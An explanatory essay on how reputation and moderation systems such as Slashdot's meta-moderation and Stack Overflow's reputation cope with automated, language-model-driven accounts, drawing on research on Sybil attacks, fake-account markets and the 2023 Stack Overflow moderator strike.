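# How community reputation and moderation systems hold up against automated AI participants

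## How communities use reputation and moderation, and what automation changes

An online community is a website, or part of one, whose members write most of what the other members read. Examples include discussion forums, question-and-answer sites, Wikipedia and open-source software projects. The members are mostly strangers and many use invented names, so the community needs a way to decide whose posts to show first, whose edits to accept and whom to trust with other people's work. A reputation system is a set of rules that turns other members' judgments of a person's past conduct into a score or privileges. Moderation means removing, hiding or correcting material that breaks the community's rules, and on many large sites volunteers do it.

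Both arrangements developed when writing a decent post took a person a few minutes of thought. A language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now writes passable posts for very little money. An AI agent, a language model that takes a series of actions by itself towards a goal, can also browse, vote and reply. An "automated participant" is any account whose posts, votes or edits come wholly or mostly from software.

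### The parts most systems share

A newcomer opens an account, usually with only a name, a password and an email address or phone number, and then contributes posts, answers, edits or code. Other members vote on these contributions, and the site adds the votes into a running score that many communities call karma. The site unlocks privileges at certain scores. A member with a little karma may get to vote, and one with a lot may get to edit or hide what others write. Moderators review whatever members or filters flag. They can delete a post, ban an account or shadowban it, which hides its posts from everyone else without telling the owner.

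The score thus gives members power over others when their writing earns approval. For example, a person who answers programming questions well for a year then helps decide what everyone else may post.

Some communities also let members judge whether moderators' decisions were fair, which is called meta-moderation. Some admit people when an existing member vouches for them, and the network of these links is called a trust graph. Others use a bridging algorithm, which scores content higher when people who usually disagree approve of it.

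*Reputation Systems* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2000) explains why a reputation system might lead strangers to behave well. Two people who will never meet again have a strong incentive to cheat each other. If other people can later see a record of how they behaved, each risks losing future dealings by cheating, an effect the political scientist Robert Axelrod called the "shadow of the future". For this to work, accounts must last long enough for their holders to expect future dealings, the site must collect and show feedback, and people must use that feedback when they decide whom to trust.

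Their main example was the auction site eBay, where buyer and seller could rate each other 1, 0 or −1 after a sale. They acknowledged that people have little reason to leave feedback, that fear of retaliation keeps them from leaving bad feedback, and that a group of sellers can inflate one another's ratings. They wrote that reputation systems "shouldn't work in theory", though eBay's seemed to work reasonably well. These problems predate language models, but inflating ratings this way used to require a group of willing sellers, and now one operator with many accounts can do it.

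### Good posts and distinct people

Votes and moderation serve two purposes that are easily confused. They hide spam, errors and abuse, and they establish that an account is a distinct person whose vote adds a judgment not already counted.

Suppose an operator runs ten accounts on a laptop repair forum and uses a language model to post correct, polite answers from each of them for three months. Real members vote the answers up, and a moderator who reads them all finds nothing to remove. Then the operator uses all ten accounts to vote for one brand of battery. The members and the moderator judged every post correctly, but one operator still gained ten votes.

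A few extra accounts can reverse a close vote. If twenty members split twelve to eight against a proposal, five more accounts voting in favor would pass it. Such accounts also make the group's judgment less reliable, because ten accounts run by one operator look like ten independent opinions but add only one. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) points out that a crowd's combined judgment can beat an expert's only if its members judge independently.

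While writing was slow, communities could get by without separating two jobs: judging the quality of posts and checking that a person was behind the account. A long record of good posts was indirect evidence of a person, because producing it took someone many hours. Language models can now produce such a record without that effort, so it is no longer good evidence of a person. Human verification checks that a person stands behind an account, without necessarily revealing which person, but it does not stop that person from posting rubbish or pasting in a model's text.

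### Cheap pseudonyms

The problem of invented names predates language models, and economists worked out much of it early. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, asked how much cooperation survives when anyone can abandon a name with a bad reputation and return under a new one.

In their model, the site randomly pairs players in each period to play a prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the other player loses 1. If both cheat, both get 0. After each period, a fraction α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up the full history of the name an opponent is using, but an existing player who takes a new name looks exactly like a newcomer.

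When names are permanent, a simple convention of cheating only those who broke the convention in the previous period keeps almost everyone honest. The average payoff is 1, apart from occasional slips. This convention collapses if players can get new names for free, because a player can cheat, collect 2, and return the next period under a new name. A convention under which newcomers "pay their dues" does hold up. A newcomer cooperates with an established player, who sometimes cheats in return. Anyone who starts over has to go through this again, so players do better by keeping a good name.

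The dues lower the average payoff to 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the turnover per period, or about 0.95 when turnover is 10%. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population with a small rate of mistakes or malice, no stable convention does appreciably better. So as long as names are free, cleverer rules will not remove the loss from distrusting newcomers, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

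Minimum karma, waiting periods and queues for a newcomer's first posts are all dues of this sort. They deter only if meeting them again is a burden, and an automated participant needs mostly computing and calendar time to meet them. Someone can build up the calendar time in advance by creating accounts and letting them age. Meta (2026), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, described a group of about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts, mass-produced in Pakistan, and judged that somebody had likely warehoused them as "pre-aged inventory". The motive is Meta's assessment, but it fits the incentive, because giving older accounts more trust creates a market for them.

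Friedman and Resnick also considered an entry fee, but objected that it hurts people unequally. In their example, a unit of money matters a hundredth as much to a wealthy player as to a poor one. Cheating once gains 1, so the fee must exceed 100 units to deter the wealthy player. A poor player's total expected payoff is only 10, so poor players would stay out at fees far too low to deter the wealthy one. An operator with cheap computing is now in the wealthy player's position, and a hobbyist with twenty free minutes is in the poor player's.

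Friedman and Resnick's preferred remedy was a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An intermediary checks each person's identity and issues them one pseudonym per community. A cryptographic technique called a blind signature lets the intermediary certify the pseudonym without seeing it, like signing the outside of a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. Other members can tell that the owner has only one pseudonym of this kind in the community, but nobody learns who the owner is. The scheme fails to the extent that people lend or sell their real identities, which Friedman and Resnick expected most people to be very reluctant to do.

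### The Sybil attack

A player in that model uses one name at a time, but in the laptop forum one party uses many at once, which is called a Sybil attack. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur defined it for computer networks that guard against faulty machines by giving the same task to several of them. This safeguard fails if those machines are actually one machine using different names. Douceur distinguished entities, the real parties, from identities, the names they present, and asked how a newcomer could prove that two identities belong to two entities.

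Without a trusted authority, participants can directly prove that they are distinct only by performing a task that a single entity could not. Douceur showed that an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as ρ participants. If the system tests identities one after another rather than all at once, the attacker can pass as any number of participants, because it can reuse the same resources for each test. If the system instead accepts anyone for whom q accepted members vouch, an attacker who holds q accepted identities can admit as many more as it likes.

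Douceur was writing about machines, so applying the argument to forums requires some care. The company or group that runs a forum is a central authority and could demand passports, but most do not want to. They rely on someone else's checks, such as a phone company's, and apply them at sign-up, one account at a time. Under those conditions, there is no limit to how many identities one attacker can create. Douceur warned that systems using other organizations' checks should know what they are relying on.

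The phone check is weak. In *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), Anton Dek, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues tracked the daily price of a text-message code for verifying a fake account, across 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. Over the year to July 2025, the average price was $4.93 in Japan, $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in Britain, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's codes worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%.

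Douceur opened his paper with a line from Donath's *Identity and Deception in the Virtual Community*, which reports a claim that only "time and energy" limit how many personas a person can keep up online. For many years, that limit was the real defence against people running many personas.

### What an account costs, and what a review costs

Comparing an account's cost with its earnings shows how much that defence was worth. Let C be the cost of creating an account and building up its history, v the amount it earns its owner each day (for example, in fees from a marketing client), and p the probability that the site removes it on any given day. If p stays constant, the account lasts 1/p days and earns v/p on average. It is profitable on average when v/p is greater than C, or when p is less than v/C.

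The following figures are illustrative. If an account earns $0.50 a day and takes $60 of labour to build, the break-even removal rate is 0.50/60, or about 0.8% a day. The accounts become unprofitable if the site removes them faster than that, so that they last less than 120 days on average. If a language model does the same work for $2 of computing, a thirtieth of the cost, the break-even rate is thirty times as high, at 25% a day, and the site has to remove accounts within four days on average.

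The formula leaves out several factors, some of which help the defender. Running costs reduce v. When the site catches some accounts before they are useful, C rises for the rest. If only one in five survives the building stage, a $2 account effectively costs $10 and the break-even rate drops to 5%. Sites also gain a great deal when catching one account exposes the others. This usually depends on the accounts behaving suspiciously alike, and Schroeder and colleagues argue that it will work less well against models that vary their wording, slang and posting hours. They base this on what the models can do and don't measure how far detection has fallen. They suggest that defenders aim to make attacks more expensive and riskier, without expecting to prevent them all.

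A community's review capacity is the number of items its volunteers can examine in a given time. If members or filters flag 1,000 posts and each takes three minutes to judge, the queue takes 50 hours, which is a full week's work for ten volunteers who each give five hours. Someone using a language model can cheaply generate another thousand posts, which would take the volunteers another 50 hours to review. Flags are also often wrong. If one flagged post in ten is automated, the volunteers spend half an hour for each automated post they find, and most of that time goes to reading posts by people who were wrongly flagged.

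In *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, Gilbert (2026) writes that keeping communities human is a new job that generative AI has given moderators on top of their old ones. She studies online communities and moderates AskHistorians, a Reddit forum where experts answer questions about history. She cites an estimate that AI generates around 5% of the content on Reddit and Wikipedia, against as much as 40% on LinkedIn, and gives volunteers part of the credit for the difference. That is plausible, though the three sites differ in much besides their moderators, and any such estimate depends on how well software can recognise machine-written text.

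### Counting what nobody caught

It is very hard to learn from a real site's own figures whether it removes 1% or 25% of its fake accounts a day. Meta told a committee of the UK Parliament that it acted against about 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2025, and that its automated systems found 99.9% of them before any user reported them. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* defines that figure as a share of the accounts the company acted on, so it leaves out any fakes the company missed. If a site had 10,000 fake accounts, and its systems found 999, a user reported one and 9,000 went unnoticed, the published rate would be 99.9% even though the company had caught only a tenth of the fakes.

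The raw counts are also hard to interpret. Meta's quarterly total was 1.4 billion at the end of 2024, 687 million in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion at the end of that year. Either more fakes or better detection could have caused that rise. Reddit removes nearly 2 million fake votes a day, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026), but nobody knows how many it misses.

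Meta estimates that the fake accounts remaining on Facebook made up about 4% of its daily active people in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth. This kind of number is more useful, but it can include only the fakes that people or software can recognise, and fluent automated accounts are the most likely to be missed.

Measuring the share of fake accounts that platforms catch requires a known set of fakes. Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) bought engagement to get one for *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, a study for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga. In autumn 2025, they put up 126 posts on seven platforms and paid commercial sellers €252 for likes, comments, shares, views and followers. They identified 30,011 accounts that supplied this engagement and checked five weeks later which still existed. The average removal rate across the platforms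 was 50.4%, up from 13% in 2024.

Their percentages can be used directly in the formula. For each one, the table gives the constant daily rate that would produce it over 35 days, and the most an account could cost at that rate and still break even at the illustrative $0.50 a day.

| Platform | Fake accounts gone after five weeks | Implied daily removal rate | Break-even cost at $0.50 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
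| VKontakte | 96% | 8.8% | $6 |
| X | 82% | 4.8% | $10 |
| YouTube, Bluesky | 55% | 2.3% | $22 |
| Facebook | 39% | 1.4% | $36 |
| Instagram | 22% | 0.7% | $71 |
| TikTok | 4% | 0.1% | $430 |

At these rates, a $60 account would lose money on every platform except Instagram and TikTok, while a $2 account would make money on all seven. The accounts on sale cost even less, roughly 1 to 72 euro cents each. User reports would not have removed most of the fakes. When Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues reported a sample, no platform removed more than a quarter of them, and X removed 2.5%.

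Removing an account does not always remove the engagement it produced. VKontakte deleted nearly all of the fake accounts, yet about 70% of the engagement bought there remained after four weeks. Where votes remain after an account is removed, they continue to produce value, so the break-even costs in the table are too low.

These were commercial spam accounts, most of them crude, and a language model that can hold a conversation is probably harder to detect. In the same publication, Cyabra, a company that detects fake accounts, analyzed this newer kind. It judged 22% of 3,622 profiles in an online argument about Russian drones over Poland to be inauthentic. Nobody had planted those profiles, so there is no way to tell how many of the 22% are real people or how many of the rest are automated.

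## Slashdot: rating comments and rating the raters

Slashdot, a technology news site founded in 1997, lets ordinary readers moderate comments and asks other readers to judge how fairly they did it. Paid editors post about two dozen stories a day, each with its own discussion. Lampe and Resnick analysed two months of the site's logs in *Slash(dot) and Burn* (2004) and found that the median story in 2003 drew 257 comments.

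Rob Malda, who founded the site and posts as CmdrTaco, arrived at this design by trial and error, as he recounted in *Slashdot Moderation* (CmdrTaco, 1999). At first the staff deleted annoying comments. When they could no longer keep up, he picked about 25 people to add or subtract points, and then 400 more whose comments the 25 had rated highly. Several dozen of the 400 abused the power and lost it immediately. Malda concluded that he could open moderation to most readers only if each of them had very little power.

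### How a comment gets its score

Every comment has a score between −1 and 5. A logged-in member's comment normally starts at 1 and an anonymous one at 0. Comments from members with very good records start at 2, and comments from members with bad records start at 0 or −1. Readers choose a threshold and see only the comments that reach it. The staff don't delete comments for their content, so anyone who sets the threshold to −1 can read everything.

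Every 30 minutes the software counts the new comments and distributes a proportionate number of tokens among eligible members. A member who collects enough tokens becomes a moderator for up to three days and gets five points. Each point raises or lowers one comment's score by one and attaches a label such as "Insightful" or "Troll". Unused points expire so that nobody can save them for a discussion they want to sway. Moderators can't post in a discussion they are moderating.

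To be eligible to moderate, a member must log in, read the site about as often as the average member and have a decent record. The software also excludes the newest few thousand accounts. Slashdot explained in its FAQ that it gives moderators five points rather than free rein over five stories because a bad moderator could wreck all five. Malda preferred a hundred unmoderated comments to a hundred that "some jerk with an axe to grind" had moderated badly.

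On Slashdot, karma comes mainly from moderators' ratings of a member's comments, and getting a story accepted also raises it. According to a staff member in Slashdot's *CowboyNeal Speaks*, the site had capped karma at 50 by February 2001, and members with karma above 20 earned the higher starting score for their comments. The cap stops members from building up so much karma that losing some for bad posts no longer affects them. The site later replaced the number with six words, from "Terrible" to "Excellent".

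In meta-moderation, members rate the moderators' decisions. The software shows a member some randomly selected moderations, each with the comment and the label, and the member marks each one "fair" or "unfair". According to Slashdot's *Moderation and Metamoderation*, the oldest 92.5% of accounts may take part. These verdicts change the moderator's karma, which helps decide who moderates next. An "unfair" verdict doesn't correct the comment's score, which stays wrong until another moderator uses a point on it.

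O'Reilly's *Comment Moderation*, part of a guide to the software behind Slashdot, describes the aim of moderation as spreading power widely while concentrating it in people who use it in a "socially desirable fashion". Other members decide what is desirable, so the system tends to preserve the standards of current participants.

### Two months of logs

Lampe and Resnick's data ran from 31 May to 30 July 2003 and covered 489,948 comments, 293,608 moderations and 1,576,937 meta-moderations. In that period, 24,069 people moderated, typically seven times each, and 18,799 meta-moderated. Apart from the paid staff, nobody moderated more than 164 times, so the work was spread widely among volunteers.

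Meta-moderators agreed with 92% of the decisions they reviewed, including 94% of the upward moderations but only 77% of the downward ones. For 453 moderators, about 2% of the total, more than half of the verdicts were unfavorable.

This is good evidence that the members shared a standard, but weaker evidence that they applied it correctly. Meta-moderators saw the original label before they judged it, which may have made them more likely to agree. Moderators also chose which comments to rate and could skip the hard ones. Lampe and Resnick suggested a better test, in which a random sample of users would say what score a sample of comments deserved.

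Moderation was slow relative to the pace of conversation. Half of a typical story's comments arrived within 174 minutes, but more than 40% of the comments that reached a score of 4 took longer than that to get there. Bad comments took a median of 28 minutes to fall to 0 or below, while good comments took a median of 148 minutes to reach 4.

Most comments got no attention from moderators at all. Only 28% received any moderation, and nearly half of those received exactly one. Position mattered a great deal:

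| Comment | Share that received any moderation |
|---|---|
| First fifth of a discussion | 59% |
| Middle of a discussion | 25% |
| Last fifth of a discussion | 7% |
| Starts a new thread | 48% |
| Replies to another comment | 22% |

The gap remained when Lampe and Resnick controlled for the writer's karma, anonymity and the comment's length, which suggests that it wasn't simply due to late comments being worse. Late comments that were eventually rated waited a median of 288 minutes, against 22 for early ones. The evidence on starting scores is less clear. Lampe and Resnick write that comments with higher starting scores got their first moderation sooner, but the medians they report rise from 37 minutes for comments starting at −1 to 108 minutes for those starting at 2.

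Moderators often left each other's mistakes uncorrected. When at least two-thirds of meta-moderators called a moderation unfair, another moderator reversed it only 34% of the time if it had raised the comment's score, and 40% if it had lowered it. Unfair markdowns were least likely to be corrected on comments at −1, where moderators reversed 25% of them, compared with 57% on comments at 4. Many readers and moderators hide low-scoring comments, so few people could notice the error.

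Lampe and Resnick saw a conflict between finding good comments quickly and limiting each moderator's power. Giving early moderators more weight would bring good comments up sooner, but it would also let each of those moderators do more damage. A site that expects automated moderators has an extra reason to keep that weight low and accept slower results.

### Meta-moderation after 2008

In 2008 the site changed what meta-moderators judge. Malda announced in his journal on Slashdot that "+" and "−" would replace "fair" and "unfair", and that members would say whether the comment itself was good. They could also do more than ten reviews a day, though the extra ones would count for less and less.

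One user wrote in a SourceForge ticket, *Change in metamoderation feels confusing* (13 September 2008), that the changed system felt "more like moderation than metamoderation". Another SourceForge user gave the example of a comment that is off topic but worth reading. The moderator who marked it "Offtopic" was right, yet a meta-moderator following the new instructions would give the comment a plus. Because that plus rates the comment, it no longer clearly shows whether the moderator did the job properly.

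The 2003 results describe a form of meta-moderation that Slashdot had replaced by the end of 2008, so they don't measure how the current version performs. The site's help page still described the original version in June 2026, with members "rating the rating" and marking moderations fair. In *Is Slashdot the Answer to Facebook's Fake News Problem?*, a discussion on Slashdot (2020), one member thought the feature had disappeared under new owners, while another discovered during the discussion that it now asked for votes on comments.

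### Getting automated accounts into the pool

From the wording of Slashdot's entry rules, I infer that they are mostly dues in Friedman and Resnick's sense, and that software can meet them by logging in, reading a moderate number of pages and waiting. In TurnKey Linux's *An experiment*, a user who set out to game the system went from neutral karma to "Excellent" in 48 hours, with six of seven test posts reaching a score of 5 and the other reaching 4. This suggests that earning karma was never the hard part, though the experiment involved only one person and took place long before anyone could have a language model write the posts.

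An account may not need to write much either. In the 2003 data, 32% of moderators, nearly 8,000 people, posted nothing during the two months. An operator's accounts could also moderate without posting, so readers would have no machine-written comments to recognise.

The age rule is weak because it excludes a fixed number of new accounts rather than all accounts created within a certain period. If the software ignores the newest 3,000 accounts, an operator can register 100 accounts to use and then 3,000 to throw away, which moves the first 100 out of the excluded group. The rule against moderating and posting in the same discussion is also weak against an operator with multiple accounts, who can post from one and moderate from another.

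The scarcity of moderation points is a stronger defense against automated accounts. Moderators averaged 13 moderations each over the two months, so 100 automated accounts would make about 1,300, or 0.4% of the total. That is too few to reshape the whole site, but enough to raise more than 400 ordinary comments from 1 to 4, or to lower 650 from 1 to −1, where moderators seldom look.

Users described something like this in the 2020 discussion. One wrote that somebody had created thousands of accounts, solving the sign-up puzzle each time, waited for any of them to receive points, and then used the points to promote the other accounts and mark down disliked members. Another said the staff knew about attacks by "script-generated accounts" with recent ID numbers. These reports come from users, some of whom were targets, but the method fits the rules closely. Points go to randomly selected accounts,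 so someone with enough accounts will always have some with points.

Users credited the staff with a marked improvement over the previous weeks, although one also noticed much less moderation overall. Several long-standing members said they had received no moderation points for years. One said staff had removed a flag that blocked their account from moderating, and had described it as an old issue they were working on. A filter that removes bad moderators can evidently remove good ones too, and each honest member it excludes makes the remaining pool easier to take over.

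By 2023 Slashdot may have started screening new users at registration. A commenter under its story *Questions Raised about Quality of Reddit's New Moderators After Protest-Related Purges* quoted a notice that administrators now approved new registrations and asked applicants what they could add to the discussion. A language model can answer that question, but a person reading the applications might notice thousands of automated ones.

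The community was also much smaller by 2023, when a commenter on ElizabethGreene's *SoylentNews Might Shut Down On June 30th* wrote that stories on Slashdot rarely drew more than 50 comments. An attacker needs fewer accounts to gain the same share of a smaller moderator pool. To make up 10% of the pool, an attacker would have to add about 2,670 accounts to the 24,069 moderators of 2003, but only 111 to a pool of 1,000.

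### Capturing a panel of five

Suppose that automated accounts make up a share q of the people eligible to meta-moderate, and that five of them judge each moderation by majority. The automated side controls the panel when it holds at least three seats. The probability is:

10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵

The three terms are the chances of holding exactly three, four and five seats. Slashdot's documentation doesn't describe fixed panels of five, but the 2003 totals give an average of 5.4 verdicts per moderation, so five is a realistic panel size. The table also gives the result for panels of 15, which would need three times as much volunteer work.

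| Automated share of the pool | Controls a panel of 5 | Controls a panel of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 0.003% |
| 20% | 5.8% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 16% | 5% |
| 40% | 32% | 21% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

Random panels therefore protect well against a small minority of dishonest members but poorly against a large one. Bigger panels improve protection as long as most members are honest, and weaken it once more than half are dishonest.

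The calculation assumes that the software picks each reviewer at random and independently, that every account is equally likely to serve, that the automated accounts all vote together and that honest reviewers always vote against them. The assumption of equal service is the least realistic, because meta-moderators volunteer and automated accounts can volunteer far more often than most people do. The median meta-moderator in 2003 gave 25 verdicts in two months. An account giving ten a day, the limit that Slashdot relaxed in 2008, would have given 610. At that rate, 287 accounts could have supplied 10% of all verdicts while making up only 1.5% of the meta-moderators, and about 1,100 could have supplied 30%. The q in the formula should therefore be the share of verdicts, which is much easier to obtain than the same share of accounts.

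Honest reviewers also make mistakes. If each approves a dishonest markdown one time in five (an illustrative figure), a panel has a 5.8% chance of approving it even with no automated reviewers. When q is 10%, that chance rises to 14%, compared with 0.9% if honest reviewers never make mistakes.

However, losing one panel need not ruin a moderator. At q = 30%, an honest moderator with 13 decisions under review would lose about two panels on average and would almost never lose most of them. A system based on a moderator's whole record is therefore harder to capture than any one panel. The danger is that unfair verdicts could gradually push out honest moderators and increase the automated share of the pool.

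An operator may also be able to get past meta-moderation without capturing anything. An automated account could make 13 moderations in two months, judging 12 comments fairly and selling the remaining point to a client. Even if every meta-moderator rated the sold moderation unfair and the other 12 fair, the account's record would be 92% fair, which was the site's average in 2003. A hundred such accounts could lift 33 comments from 1 to 4, and each account would look like a typical moderator.

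## Stack Overflow: reputation for answers after ChatGPT

Stack Overflow, founded in 2008, is a question-and-answer site for programmers. It is the busiest of more than 170 sites in the Stack Exchange network, which one company runs with the help of volunteer moderators. Each upvote on an answer earns its writer 10 points of reputation, the site's name for karma, and members gain privileges as their total grows. Slashdot's moderators, by contrast, get five points that expire after three days if unused.

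### What reputation unlocks

Stack Overflow's 2009 blog post *A Theory of Moderation* calls reputation "a (very) rough measurement" of how much the community trusts someone. At that time, members needed 15 points to flag posts, 500 to review posts by new users, and 2,000 to edit any question or answer. Members now need 125 points to vote a post down, and 3,000 points and certain badges to stand for election as a moderator.

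A member with 10,000 points, the equivalent of a thousand upvotes, gets moderation tools. According to Stack Overflow's *New 10k Rep Tools Now Available* (2009), these members can see and restore deleted posts, vote to delete questions that have been closed for two days, and browse lists of recent deletions and of new users' posts. Deleting a question this way takes several members' votes, whereas elected moderators can act alone.

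Stack Overflow says members earn reputation by "convincing" others that they know what they are talking about. For years, being convincing was a reasonable sign of knowledge, because someone who didn't understand a programming problem could rarely write a convincing answer to it.

### Five days in 2022

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, and Stack Overflow's moderators banned answers written with it on 5 December. According to ITPro's *Stack Overflow temporarily bans ChatGPT from platform*, the moderators said that ChatGPT was correct too rarely and that posting its answers was "substantially harmful" to the site and its readers. The answers read well and arrived faster than volunteers could check them.

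For *AI Didn't Start the Fire*, Wu, Ajmani and colleagues (2025) analysed 2,070 messages from the network's policy forum and interviewed 14 current and former users, moderators and employees. They report that many of the people posting AI-generated answers were newcomers who wanted reputation quickly. Long-term contributors called the practice "copy-and-paste abuse". As far as anyone could tell, most of the posters were individuals using a chatbot, not operators with fleets of accounts, but the site still had to deal with answers that had taken almost no effort to write.

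Soon after ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow made new users wait 30 minutes between posts instead of 3. A new account could then post at most 48 answers a day, down from 480. If each answer took ten minutes to check, a volunteer would still need eight hours to check all 48.

Ecker, a Stack Overflow user, calculated how the change affected an honest newcomer. A new account starts with 1 point and needs 124 more to escape the limit. At one upvote per answer, that takes 13 answers. A newcomer could post them in 36 minutes before the change, but needed at least six hours after it. Ecker expected this to discourage people permanently. The longer wait is another of the dues Friedman and Resnick describe, and it burdens people more than software.

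### Why the votes lagged

A reader can upvote a fluent answer in seconds, but may have to run the code to find out that it is wrong. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Kou and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT's answers to 517 Stack Overflow questions with human answers, and found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's. Participants in its user study overlooked the errors 39% of the time, and preferred ChatGPT's answers 35% of the time because they were comprehensive and well written. *Are We Ready to Embrace Generative AI for Software Q&A?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) also found human answers better, by 10% on an overall score. Both results describe ChatGPT as it was in 2023, and more accurate models weaken the accuracy argument for a ban.

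The points system made the problem worse. An upvote gives an answer's writer 10 points and a downvote takes away only 2, so the writer gains points overall whenever more than one vote in six is positive. Suppose that voters miss errors as often as Kabir and colleagues' participants did, and that those who miss them vote up while the rest vote down. A wrong answer with 100 votes would get 39 up and 61 down. Its score of −22 would warn readers off, but its writer would still gain 268 points (390 from upvotes minus 122 from downvotes). Deleting the answer normally takes the points back, which is one reason the moderators relied on deletion.

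In *The Consequences of Generative AI for UGC and Online Community Engagement*, Burtch, Lee and Chen (2023) compared answers posted between October 2022 and March 2023 with answers from the same months a year earlier, including only those that received at least one vote. Over the four months after ChatGPT's release, the probability that an answer had a negative score rose by about 2 percentage points on average, and by about 10 points by the end. The rise became statistically significant only several weeks after the release, when the moderators' ban was already in force. Part of this delay may reflect more people taking up ChatGPT rather than voters taking time to notice errors.

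The rise was largest in topics such as Azure, Excel and Docker, where the number of questions had fallen least. Burtch and colleagues argue that ChatGPT was bad at these topics, so people kept asking about them on the site, while others pasted in ChatGPT's bad answers.

### The dispute over false positives

On 29 May 2023, the company privately instructed moderators to stop using AI detectors in their decisions. The next day it published a version of the policy with a very strict standard of evidence for suspensions. Moderators said the private text went further and prevented them from removing almost any AI-written answers, but the company did not let them publish it.

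The company's argument rested on four sets of figures, some of which it released only after the moderators objected:

- It tested detectors on the network's posts and found that they often flagged human writing, possibly as much as 30% of the time.
- The share of frequent answerers who got suspended had risen from about 0.4% to about 6.6% since ChatGPT's release.
- From the number of suspensions, it calculated that people must be posting at least 330 ChatGPT answers a week, but its own measurement found fewer than 100.
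- Users in Pakistan received 3.6 times as many suspensions for ChatGPT use as their share of participation would predict, and users in India 1.75 times as many, while for the United States the figure was 0.6.

The measurement behind the third item relied on the hidden drafts that the site saves while someone writes a post. From these, the company could see who pasted in large blocks of text and who typed. Pasting jumped after ChatGPT's release and returned to its earlier level around the start of May 2023. The company inferred that most AI-written answers had gone and that moderators were now suspending innocent people. However, the measurement misses people who retype a ChatGPT answer or rewrite it in the box. The gap between 330 and 100 means that either the moderators were flagging too many people or the measurement was missing too many answers, and it's impossible to tell which from the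 figures alone.

Moderators replied that the company was criticizing a method they didn't rely on. Zoe, a moderator, told the developer news site DevClass that most of their detection didn't rely on AI detectors "precisely because they're unreliable". They looked at patterns of behaviour and combined several techniques. The company had given them no data linking detectors' errors to wrongful suspensions. Users also pointed out that detectors return a score, so the false-positive rate depends on the threshold a moderator chooses. A moderator who acts only on extreme scores will wrongly flag far fewer people than one who acts on anything above 50%. The company had not published the threshold it tested.

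The country figures drew the sharpest reply. Another user, starball, argued that people in some countries might simply post more ChatGPT answers, and cited the site's 2023 survey, in which 83.6% of respondents from India used or planned to use AI tools. The objection is fair, since unequal suspension rates don't prove bias, but people who use AI tools don't necessarily post their output. To test for bias, the company would have needed to know how many suspensions were wrong in each country. It did report an unprecedented number of appeals in which staff couldn't verify the reason for a suspension, though some of those suspensions may still have been correct.

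### What a flag is worth

Burtch and colleagues' test of detectors helps explain how both sides could be partly right. They took 500 answers posted shortly before ChatGPT's release, had ChatGPT answer the same questions, and ran several detectors on both sets of answers. When the best detector was set to flag only answers it scored above 99.98%, nearly 80% of the answers it flagged were ChatGPT's.

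Half of the answers in that test came from ChatGPT, however, and on the real site the share was much smaller. Let π be the share of answers that are machine-written, and let L be how many times likelier a machine-written answer is to trigger a flag than a human one. The share of flags that are correct is:

πL / (πL + 1 − π)

A result of 80% when π is one half means L is 4. The middle column of the table uses this L with smaller shares. In the last column, a moderator also requires two other signs, such as a sudden change in writing style and implausibly fast answering, each assumed to be five times as likely when an answer is machine-written as when it is human-written. If the signs are independent, L becomes 4 × 5 × 5, or 100. These added signs are illustrative.

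| Machine-written share of answers | Correct flags, detector alone | Correct flags, detector and two other signs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 99% |
| 10% | 31% | 92% |
| 3% | 11% | 76% |
| 1% | 4% | 50% |

If 3% of answers are machine-written, about nine in ten of the detector's flags fall on people, so the company was right that detectors alone can't justify suspensions. Requiring several signs of machine writing prevents most of these false flags, which supports the moderators. Their position is still weakened because the signs probably aren't independent. Some people naturally write polished, formulaic English, which can both trigger a detector and make a moderator suspicious. The table also shows that as AI-written answers become rarer, a larger share of the same method's flags are wrong. A procedure that worked in December 2022 could have been much less accurate by May 2023, even if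 moderators were just as careful.

Neither side published the number that mattered most, the share of suspended users who had not used ChatGPT.

### The strike and the settlement

The moderators went on strike on 5 June 2023. Zoe counted 15 of Stack Overflow's 24 active moderators among the strikers. The company told DevClass that 11% of moderators across the network had stopped some of their work, and later said 22%, according to IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow*. These percentages are compatible with Zoe's count because participation was much heavier on Stack Overflow, the network's busiest site. By 9 June, more than 1,100 people had signed the strikers' open letter, including over 100 of the network's 538 moderators.

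The company relied on volunteers it neither paid nor controlled to review posts, and they also switched off SmokeDetector, a spam-detection tool they had built. On Server Fault, a Stack Exchange site for system administrators, the tool had typically helped to remove a persistent group's spam within five minutes. A moderator told IT Brew that during the strike, spam often stayed up for half an hour or more.

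AI-written answers triggered the strike, but the contributors Wu and colleagues interviewed traced it to years of distrust. In 2019 the company removed a well-known moderator without warning, and several others resigned. It also proposed letting people vote without earning reputation first, which contributors saw as giving up quality control. One former moderator thought the same AI problem would not have caused a strike in 2015. Wu and colleagues approached 195 people to get 14 interviews, and those who agreed may have felt more strongly than most.

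Negotiators reached an agreement on 2 August, and striking moderators voted 50 to 0 to end the strike. Stack Exchange then withdrew its policy, called it "obviously flawed", and apologised to moderators who had read it as an accusation of racism. Under the interim rules, a moderator could act on one strong indicator of AI writing or several weak ones. Moderators didn't have to file this evidence every time, but had to produce it if staff asked. The company also agreed to warn people that the site prohibited AI-generated content when they pasted text into the answer box.

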